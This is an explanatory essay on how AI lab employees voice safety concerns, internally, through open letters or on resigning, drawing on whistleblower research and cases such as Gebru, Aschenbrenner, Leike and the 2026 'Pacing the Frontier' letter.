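# Why AI lab employees raise safety concerns after leaving rather than from inside

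## What can a worried AI lab employee do?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees say openly that the technology could kill everyone, and researchers elsewhere share the worry to a degree. Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced systems.

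A worried employee can raise the concern inside the company, keep quiet, leave, or go public. In July 2026 more than a thousand current lab employees, including the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a public letter about the pace of AI development. The common belief that lab staff speak up only after leaving may therefore be out of date. It comes partly from the cases of several researchers who resigned over the past few years and published their warnings as they left.

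### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. Hirschman's later essay *Exit, Voice, and the State* restates the main options, which are to stay and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice) or to leave (exit). Exit is all or nothing and requires no explanation, whereas voice requires saying what is wrong and can range "from faint grumbling to violent protest", a line of Hirschman's quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*. Loyalty, in the 1970 book, is the attachment that stops people leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice some time to work.

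Other researchers carried the scheme over to employees, tested it, and added a fourth response, neglect. (The psychologist Caryl Rusbult had first worked out a four-way version for close personal relationships.) Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, place the four on a grid, active or passive along one axis and constructive or destructive along the other:

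| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice: discussing the problem with a supervisor, suggesting solutions, seeking outside help | Exit: quitting, transferring, looking for another job, even thinking about quitting |
| Passive | Loyalty: waiting and hoping for improvement while supporting the organisation | Neglect: less effort, lateness, more errors |

The grid fits AI labs only roughly. Rusbult and colleagues point out that "destructive" refers to the relationship between employee and employer. A resignation that alerted the public to a real danger would therefore still count as destructive. And a researcher who sees a danger, tells nobody and hopes for the best counts as loyal, even though the concern goes unheard, just as a neglectful colleague's would.

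Silence is a better word for that researcher's behaviour. It means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it, so it doesn't apply to someone who never noticed the problem. In *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2014) treats silence as the counterpart of upward voice, which means voluntarily passing suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation.

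*Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) describes two fields that hardly read each other's work. Scholars of industrial relations study unions, grievance procedures and other collective machinery. They assume that workers and management want different things, and they treat exit as the main alternative to voice. Scholars of organisational behaviour study whether individuals speak up to a boss. They assume that interests largely align, and they treat silence as the alternative. An AI lab employee faces both alternatives, often staying silent for months and then leaving. Neither field's view of motive fits this employee very well. A researcher who fears that a model will help someone build a weapon is not pressing a grievance about pay or hours, nor mainly trying to make the company run better, because the people at risk are mostly outside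 the company.

For an AI lab, voice is best defined narrowly, as telling someone inside the organisation who has the power to act about a problem or an improvement. Exit means leaving, with or without giving a reason. Whistleblowing is harder to define because the literature disagrees about whether it is a form of voice. Rusbult and colleagues count it as voice, while Wilkinson and colleagues say the organisational behaviour field generally keeps the two apart. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a widely used 1985 definition that covers disclosure by current or former members to anyone who "may be able to effect action". It also gives a narrower definition that covers only disclosure outside the normal channels. The broad definition suits AI labs better, since the same person may take the same facts to a compliance officer first and a government agency later. Whistleblowing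 here therefore means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, and it overlaps with voice when that person is a colleague.

In a public resignation, an employee leaves and says publicly that a concern about the employer or its technology was a reason. In Hirschman's terms, this is a hybrid of exit and voice, because the employee states a complaint but does not remain a member of the organization.

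### The routes, from the next desk to the front page

The table orders the possible routes by distance from the employee's own team.

| Route | Who hears it | Who can identify the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager | The manager, and whoever the manager chooses to tell | The manager and those same people |
| Formal channel, such as a hotline or compliance officer | The staff or outside firm that runs the channel | The people who run it, if the report carries a name; otherwise anyone who can guess from the details |
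| Board of directors | Directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive | Directors, and probably executives once directors start asking questions |
| Regulator | Officials with legal powers over the company | The officials, if the employee gives a name; the company may guess when an inquiry begins |
| Anonymous talk to a journalist | The journalist, then readers, including management | The journalist; the company has to guess |
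| Joint letter by current staff | The public, governments, colleagues and staff at rival labs | Everyone, for those who sign by name; for the rest, at most the organisers |
| Named statement while employed | The public and the employer at the same moment | Everyone |
| Public resignation | The public, the former employer and former colleagues | Everyone |

People in most organisations start near the top of that list. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* says that the great majority who report bad practice tell someone inside, and that they do not want to cause bad publicity. They tend to go to the press or a government agency when the organisation punishes or discourages internal reports and the practice gets worse. AI labs may or may not follow this pattern.

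AI labs have formal channels for raising concerns, at least on paper. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline for staff concerns by June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* An employee who reports anonymously could still be identified by their writing style, or by describing a meeting that only four people attended.

The board seems to be the most powerful body an employee can take a concern to inside the company, but an episode at OpenAI suggests that its power is conditional. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Platformer, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, he returned within five days, and most of the old board left. The staff had used the threat of exit as a form of voice, much as Hirschman's scheme allows, and reversed the directors' decision. A lone employee who takes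 a concern to a board should probably keep in mind that the directors also need the rest of the workforce.

Employees who raise concerns more publicly lose control over who hears them. The signatories of a joint letter are also part of its audience. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers a letter about military uses of AI whose signatories accused the US government of playing the labs off against one another. They said the letter was partly meant to show staff at rival companies where the others stood, which no conversation with a manager could have done.

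The largest case is the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously.

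The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic signed the letter by name, so for many staff, signing can hardly have been an act of defiance. How far outside the team an employee raises a concern is evidently a poor guide to the career risk, since a public letter that the boss has signed may be safer than a blunt talk with a manager. Yet almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have wanted to avoid messages from strangers and reporters, but their reasons can't be determined from the list.

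Individual staff less often make statements under their own names. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted similar views and said they were his own, not the company's. Nolan reports that both were responding to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. Coxon's name is also on the July list, so Coxon had used two of the routes within about six weeks.

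### What the concern is about

Which of these routes is any use depends heavily on the content of the worry. Three kinds of concern need separating.

The simplest concern to raise is a breach of law, such as lying to investors or ignoring a reporting duty. The legal department should want to know about it, a regulator may have the power to act, and the law protects some, though not all, of the people who report such things. The employee and the person hearing the report can consult the same legal text, so their argument is about whether the facts match it.

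An employee can report a breach of the company's own safety commitments in a similar way, though these carry less force than a law. If a lab promises to finish certain tests before releasing a model and then releases it with the tests half done, the employee can point to the promise and show that the lab broke it. Someone inside the company is presumably responsible for keeping the promise, and the directors may care that it was broken. Reporting the breach outside the company is less straightforward, because a voluntary promise may not be legally binding. If a legislature makes such promises enforceable, breaking them becomes illegal.

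The remaining kind of concern is about a lawful strategy that the employee thinks is dangerous. The company is breaking no rules or promises and is doing what its leaders said it would do, but the employee believes this could end in catastrophe. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was of this kind. In Coxon's account, staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful.

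An employee who objects to the lab's strategy can take the complaint to several people, but none of them has the job of receiving it. The manager did not choose the strategy and cannot change it. The compliance officer looks for a broken rule and finds none. The executives chose the strategy, and the board approved it or at least let it stand. A regulator has no violation to pursue.

Speaking up inside a lab is less useful if the leaders already agree about the danger, because it helps most when it tells them something new, such as a failed test they have not heard about. Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that the companies build anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, a worried researcher who meets with the chief executive may find that the executive shares the worry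 but has reasons for carrying on.

Arguing about strategy internally can still be worthwhile. Senior researchers are hard to replace, labs do change course, and in 2023 OpenAI staff got the board's firing of the chief executive reversed, though they were siding with the chief executive and had most of the company behind them. But an employee who objects to racing is asking the people who chose that strategy to change it, and often wants rival companies to change theirs too. No single lab can make that happen across the industry, which is one reason to address a government or the public, even for an employee who trusts management completely.

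### General warnings and specific allegations

Lab staff who speak publicly either give a general warning that AI is dangerous or moving too fast, without accusing their employer of a particular failing, or make a specific allegation that a named employer did, or failed to do, a particular thing. News coverage tends not to distinguish between the two.

A specific allegation is easier to check than a general warning. In an invented example, a lab called Halden releases a model called H3 on 12 May. One employee gives a general warning: "H3 is the most powerful system we have built, nobody knows how to control what comes after it, and the whole industry should slow down." Halden could agree with all of this and change nothing. Another employee makes a specific allegation: "Halden's safety policy promises a completed biological-weapons test before any launch. H3 went out on 12 May and the test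 finished on 30 May." A reporter could check this allegation against the policy and the two dates, and Halden could deny it.

Something close to that agreement happened in July 2026, when OpenAI said it supported the aim of the pacing letter and hoped to contribute to the work. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee can therefore give a general warning without opposing their employer.

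Some statements are hard to classify as either a specific allegation or a general warning. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This strictly meets the definition of a specific allegation, since it names the employer and something the employer lacks. But it is closer in spirit to a general warning, because Marks described much the same gap across the whole industry and neither of them accused Anthropic of hiding it.

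Employees worried about a lawful strategy have no breach to allege, so their concerns naturally come out as general warnings. A warning may also be general because a lawyer removed the specifics. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about AI risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Platformer found only one specific claim in the accompanying press interview, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin, but also complained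 that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to actual product decisions. Both could be true, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a signatory has nothing specific to report or isn't allowed to report it.

Detail also makes the employee easier to identify, whichever route they pick. Thousands of people could have written the general warning about H3, but perhaps a dozen knew when the biological-weapons test finished, and Halden could list them within hours.

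## Do AI lab staff really wait until they have left?

Most people who become known as whistleblowers seem to have told somebody about the danger while they still had the job. The belief that lab staff wait until they have left confuses the day an employee first tells someone with the day the public hears about it. An employee who warns a manager in March, resigns in September and publishes an essay in October will look to its readers as if they waited until October. However, the people who criticize their own AI lab publicly and under their own names still seem to be mainly those who are leaving or have left.

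### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

The most useful figures come from outside AI. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers to advise governments on setting up an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded, among dozens of other things, whom the person told first and last.

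Some of the figures are ranges because the answer could not always be found. The low end assumes that none of the unknown cases fits the description, and the high end assumes that all of them do.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The first report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went to someone outside | at least 83% |
| An insider reported while still employed | at least 77% |
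| The first report came within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | at least 67% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |

About 23 of the 30 (77 percent) reported while still employed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders wait until they have left. Fifteen reported internally first, so at least eight of the other 15 must have gone to an outsider first while still employed.

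The figure for first reports made inside looks low. Ethical Systems says the great majority of people who report concerns do so internally. Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* (2015), a law firm's summary of the US financial regulator's annual report, puts the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally or knew the company was already aware at about 80 percent. Knowing that the company is aware is not the same as complaining, so the two figures don't measure quite the same behaviour, but the gap between them is large.

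Fame probably explains part of it. Lists of notable whistleblowers include leaks of secret documents but not complaints that a manager fixes in a week, and a fifth of the 30 cases come from intelligence work. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leans towards famous cases and contains only tips that succeeded, but they reply that research without the fame bias has also found people turning to more independent, external recipients with each attempt. That is reasonable support for the shift from inside to outside, but it does little to support the starting figure of 50 percent. With only 30 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, even among the people on the lists.

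The retaliation figure may also be inflated because the cases are famous, and a sacking makes a better story than a quiet correction. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, followed by unjust dismissal, and four of the 30 people received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent of them.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI labs. The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, several times as many as OpenAI or Anthropic. More importantly, all 30 people were reporting wrongdoing, most often fraud or safety violations. An employee who objects to a lawful strategy of racing ahead has no wrongdoing to report, and may behave differently.

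### Cases from AI and technology companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers and advisers, searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies. It found more than 70 and narrowed them to cases about AI safety risks or about the companies building the most advanced models. By March 2026 it had published 22 of these, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. AIWI worked from public material and asked the whistleblowers for comments, but did not contact the companies.

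Only one of the six named cases comes squarely from the AI labs, that of Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the other signatories of the June 2024 letter, whom AIWI counts as one case. The other five are Frances Haugen at Facebook, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Shane Jones at Microsoft, and Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google. Some of their concerns had little to do with advanced AI models. Haugen's was mainly about how Facebook ranked posts, and Poulson's was about a censored search engine that Google was building for China.

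In its announcement of the collection, AIWI says that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first in all six cases. In its database, AIWI says only that a majority did, and lists the Haugen and Kokotajlo cases as external from the start. AIWI's longer account, *Frances Haugen*, describes her leaving Facebook in May 2021 and giving documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, the US financial regulator and Congress that autumn, and includes no internal complaint. Haugen may well have complained to a manager at some point, but the case files support four out of six, and the "all six" claim shouldn't be repeated without that caveat.

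Going public looks different from speaking inside, even in this tiny sample. Haugen, Kokotajlo and Poulson had all left by the time they made their disclosures, and Gebru's case blew up when Google pushed the researcher out. Jones, who took a complaint about an image generator to a US regulator and the Senate, still works at Microsoft. (How the departures from the labs themselves unfolded is a longer story.)

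The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all became public through journalists. They are stronger evidence against the popular belief than the named cases, because many of the sources had not left. Judging by the descriptions in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, only one case relies solely on former employees. Two cite both current and former staff. Several others cite people described as employees, engineers or insiders at the company, and the remainder mostly cite "people familiar with the matter", which could mean anyone from a current researcher to a supplier. In two of the cases the insiders were mainly government employees or officials, so their actions are not evidence of how lab staff behave.

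Only one case is built on the accounts of former employees. More than half a dozen people who had worked at X or xAI told the *Washington Post* about the companies' handling of sexual content, and the newspaper reported that safety teams there had "repeatedly warned management" that the AI tools could produce images of child abuse. Although the newspaper's sources spoke to it after leaving, at least some staff had evidently raised concerns repeatedly while they still worked there.

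AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing named disclosure, with 16 cases in one year against six in nearly a decade. The trend may be real, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Reporters have always relied on unnamed sources, few of whom would call themselves whistleblowers. One of the 16 cases is about slow progress in building OpenAI's data centres, which poses little danger to anyone. AIWI also says that in every anonymous case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. That is very difficult to establish without hearing from the companies or knowing who the sources were.

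### Why outsiders mostly see leavers

A company where most worried employees raise their concerns internally could look, from outside, like one where everyone waits until they have left. Suppose that Halden, the made-up lab from earlier, has 200 worried employees, and 120 of them raise the concern with someone inside who could act on it. Seventy are satisfied with the answer or drop the matter, 30 stay but remain dissatisfied, and 20 leave. Five of the 20 who leave then go public, as does one of the 30 who stay.

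| Worried employees at Halden | Number | Spoke inside | Went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoke, then were satisfied or dropped it | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Spoke, stayed dissatisfied | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Spoke, then left | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 6 |

Sixty percent of Halden's worried employees raised their concerns internally, including all five who later resigned and spoke publicly. A newspaper reader sees only the six people who spoke publicly, five of them after leaving, and concludes that Halden's staff keep quiet until they leave.

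If only the six people who resigned publicly had raised concerns internally, the share of worried employees at Halden who did so would fall from 60 percent to 3 percent, but the newspapers would print the same stories. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a count of public resignations about how many people spoke up internally first.

In the example, a quarter of the employees who left went public, compared with one in 30 of the dissatisfied employees who stayed. If real labs are anything like this, the popular belief that staff wait until they have left is fairly accurate for public criticism but not for speaking up in general.

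The collections by Beri and Baker and by AIWI both start from people who became known. Both miss the 70 employees whose complaints never left the lab, which makes internal voice look rarer and less successful than it is. They also miss the 80 who said nothing, which makes worried employees as a group look braver than they are. These errors have opposite effects, and there is no obvious way to tell which is larger. A confidential survey of lab staff would help, as would the labs' own counts of internal reports.

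### Letters from current staff

Joint letters are easier to check, because most signatories state where they work or used to work. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (June 2024), had 13 signatories. Eight were former employees, six named and two anonymous. Of the five current employees, four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, but nobody still employed there signed by name.

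In 2024, then, the popular belief was fairly accurate, at least for named public statements. But "former employee" covers people with very different histories. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, one of the organisers, Daniel Ziegler, had left OpenAI in 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT, so Ziegler had hardly been holding back a complaint until leaving.

The signatories asked the labs for four commitments:

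- not to use agreements against criticism, or the threat of lost shares, to silence people with risk-related concerns;
- to provide an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to allow current and former staff to raise such concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

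They also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. Much of what they asked for was a way to raise concerns without going public, although they have a reputation for doing so.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticized the letter. He argued that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported. An employee who goes public may therefore upset people who share the worry, as well as executives.

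Things had changed by February 2026, when current staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The US defence department had demanded that AI companies let it use their models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and the signatories urged their own leaders to keep refusing too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar later put the number at nearly a thousand. Everyone in Engadget's count was a verified current employee, and about half gave their names. The organisers came from outside the companies, so no employee had to take the risk of starting the letter.

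At the same time, more than 100 Google employees working on AI asked for the same limits internally, in a letter to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder. The letter is an example of voice in the narrow sense. Outsiders know about it only because a newspaper found out, and they can't tell how many such letters stay private.

"We Will Not Be Divided" counts as mild dissent. The signatories wanted their employers to turn down a powerful customer while both companies were in talks with the defence department about classified work. But they were asking leaders to continue what they were already doing. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company would hold to the same limits as Anthropic, so OpenAI's staff and chief executive were, at least officially, on the same side.

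### Is a letter still dissent if the chief executive signs it?

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter, is the largest of these and the hardest to interpret. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day and soon gained more. thezvi gives 1,224, and a later count quoted by the software developer Simon Willison is 1,324. The letter is enough to show that current lab staff will put their names to a public statement about the dangers of AI.

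By signing, they were not necessarily disagreeing with their employers. The statement criticises no company and, as Nolan points out, does not call for any company to slow down now. It describes every lab and every country as caught in the same competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic noted that several of its co-founders had signed. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

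At Anthropic, signing was closer to joint lobbying than to dissent. Participation across the labs fits this reading, since the rate was highest at the lab whose chief executive had signed. In a rough calculation reproduced by thezvi, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures by each company's LinkedIn headcount and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. But Anthropic also tends to attract people who worry about AI, which could produce the same pattern without any influence from the chief executive.

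xAI is more telling. thezvi noticed that it was the one major lab conspicuously missing from the list. Yet xAI accounts for more of AIWI's anonymous cases than any company except OpenAI. Its staff apparently had things to say and said them to reporters. One explanation is that employees sign letters where management approves and leak where it doesn't, though one lab is thin evidence for a rule.

Anonymity became less common with each letter. Four of the five current employees who signed in 2024 withheld their names, as did about half of the signatories in February 2026 and just under a quarter in July. This may be because each letter was safer to sign than the one before, rather than because staff grew braver. The 2024 signatories accused the labs of hiding information and gagging staff, while the July 2026 signatories made no accusations.

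Achiam's name supports the more mundane explanation. He criticized the first letter in 2024 as damaging trust, yet he appears in the copy of the July list saved by akrolsmir. So do Nanda and Ziegler, who both signed the first letter. Ziegler was a former employee of one lab in 2024 and by July worked at another, Anthropic. A critic of the first letter could sign the later one without changing position, because the later one contained no confidential information and no demands on any lab.

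thezvi thinks the wording is deliberately mild, leaving the worst dangers vague so that people with different beliefs about them can all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement played down the dangers for this reason. Both are probably right. The organisers chose a longer list of names over a blunter letter.

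Seventy signatories had left public comments by the end of the first day, and a few came close to criticising their employer. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Most wrote only about the industry as a whole or about governments. Management's endorsement of a letter can apparently protect signatories who make somewhat sharper remarks than the letter contains, but few made such remarks.

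### Sharper charges, without names

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, is the best recent source for direct criticism of lab executives by people who may still work for them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

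The sources also made a complaint that is not in "Pacing the Frontier". Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with the claim by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that concern at AI developers rises with seniority. The two accounts may both be true, at different companies or for different executives. Executives could also be very concerned about a risk and still seem not concerned enough to the people working on it.

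The companies disputed the implication. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Mills's article is evidence that staff raise concerns inside the labs as well as outside, without waiting until they resign. The sources described ongoing arguments within the labs about whether to release the next models, or to train them at all. It is harder to tell how widespread these concerns are. OpenAI and Anthropic together have roughly 16,000 employees, according to LinkedIn, and the article's sources numbered about two dozen, including people outside both companies. Even if all of them had been current employees, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the workforce.

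## What happened in the best-documented departures?

Outsiders can reconstruct ten departures from AI labs between 2020 and October 2026 in some detail. In five, there is decent evidence that the person first raised a concern inside the company. In the other five, it is unclear whether they did. Most of the evidence comes from the people who left, who have an obvious reason to say they tried, and the companies have seldom given their own version of what happened in private.

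### Timnit Gebru's paper at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors, some from outside the company, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. They warned that these models absorb prejudice and abuse from the internet text they learn from, use a lot of energy, and write fluently enough to mislead people.

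Gebru submitted the paper to Google's usual review of staff research. Her manager approved it before executives blocked publication, according to AIWI. Management told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list for women about how the paper had been handled and about Google's record on diversity.

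Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached its reviewers too late and had ignored relevant work. Both sides agree on most of the events but disagree about whether her conditional offer to leave was a resignation and whether the objections to the paper were scientific.

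Gebru then told her story publicly, published the paper and founded her own research institute. According to AIWI, the consequences included an open letter with 7,000 signatures, a congressional inquiry and changes to Google's AI ethics work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for how the episode had unfolded. But within three months Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The changes to Google's ethics work are therefore hard to count as a victory for the people who had raised the concern.

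Gebru raised her concerns while she was still employed. She was trying to publish research with her employer's approval, and the dispute became public because she lost her job over it.

### Five people who left OpenAI in 2024

Four of these five belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which included Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders. The fifth, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance.

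Of these former employees, OpenAI dismissed only Aschenbrenner. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and executives, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, executives were very unhappy that the board had seen it, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

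OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety preparations, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after taking out the sensitive parts. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him over the document, rather than giving him another warning, because of his security memo. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

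OpenAI confirms that Aschenbrenner raised his concerns internally, something companies rarely confirm, and Aschenbrenner admits that he shared a document outside the company. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had shared the same document but had never written to the board, and only the people who made the decision could answer that. Aschenbrenner later published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the speed of AI progress and the weakness of lab security, and then started an investment firm. There is no public evidence that his memo changed OpenAI's security.

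Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that, while at OpenAI, he had urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". He said Altman had claimed to agree, but nothing much had changed. (AIWI's database lists this case as external from the start, which is probably wrong.) Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly if it created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people.

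That is a prediction about a company's character, and it would be hard to check. Kokotajlo made a more concrete contribution afterwards by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him his shares. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back shares from critics after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. AIWI also credits his case with influencing California's AI safety law, SB 53, but concedes in the same announcement that the direct link is unknown.

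Leike made a more concrete complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time before they reached a breaking point. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say which executives he had argued with or how they had responded. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never received it.

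Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the superalignment team, then announced a new board committee on safety and security before the end of May. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Like him, a worried lab researcher can change employers and continue the same work in the same industry, which many whistleblowers in other industries cannot do.

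Saunders had left three months before Leike but did not speak to TIME until June. He said he had joined OpenAI in 2021 hoping to find a company grappling with how much power people would keep if machines could do their work. He thought that after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI was putting off such questions in favour of new products. It is unclear whether he told anyone with authority at OpenAI about this while he worked there.

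Saunders's sharpest criticism was of Altman, whom he called "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". He said Altman felt the need to sit on every body that might oversee him, including the new safety committee. OpenAI declined to comment to TIME on this, but said in a general statement that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. Altman left the committee three months later. OpenAI did not attribute his departure to Saunders's criticism, which others had also made.

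In September 2024 Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems. His testimony somewhat supports what Aschenbrenner had written about security, although the two men had worked on the same team and may have drawn on the same conversations.

Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, is the exception because he never gave a safety reason for leaving. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, changed his mind within days, and left the following May. His parting message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that he resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should get, whereas TIME reported in June 2024 that his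 reasons were unknown. TIME's account is safer because, although such disputes were certainly going on, nobody has shown that they were why he left.

Before he left, Sutskever raised his concerns forcefully inside the company. In sworn testimony in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, he said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared the memo would leak. Sutskever was one of the most senior people in the company, and he was writing to the only people who could remove its chief executive. They removed Altman, but he returned about five days later. A law firm later investigated and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the new board declared full confidence in him.

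### Two resignations in February 2026

In mid-February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safety guardrails at the most powerful labs had publicly quit within the past week. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, who both resigned around that time, had very different complaints.

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. In the resignation letter he posted on 9 February, he said that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as from AI. The closest he came to criticising Anthropic was a remark, which he also applied to himself, about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning* summarises this as a difficulty inside fast-moving organisations. He gave no example of a decision in which Anthropic had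 set its values aside.

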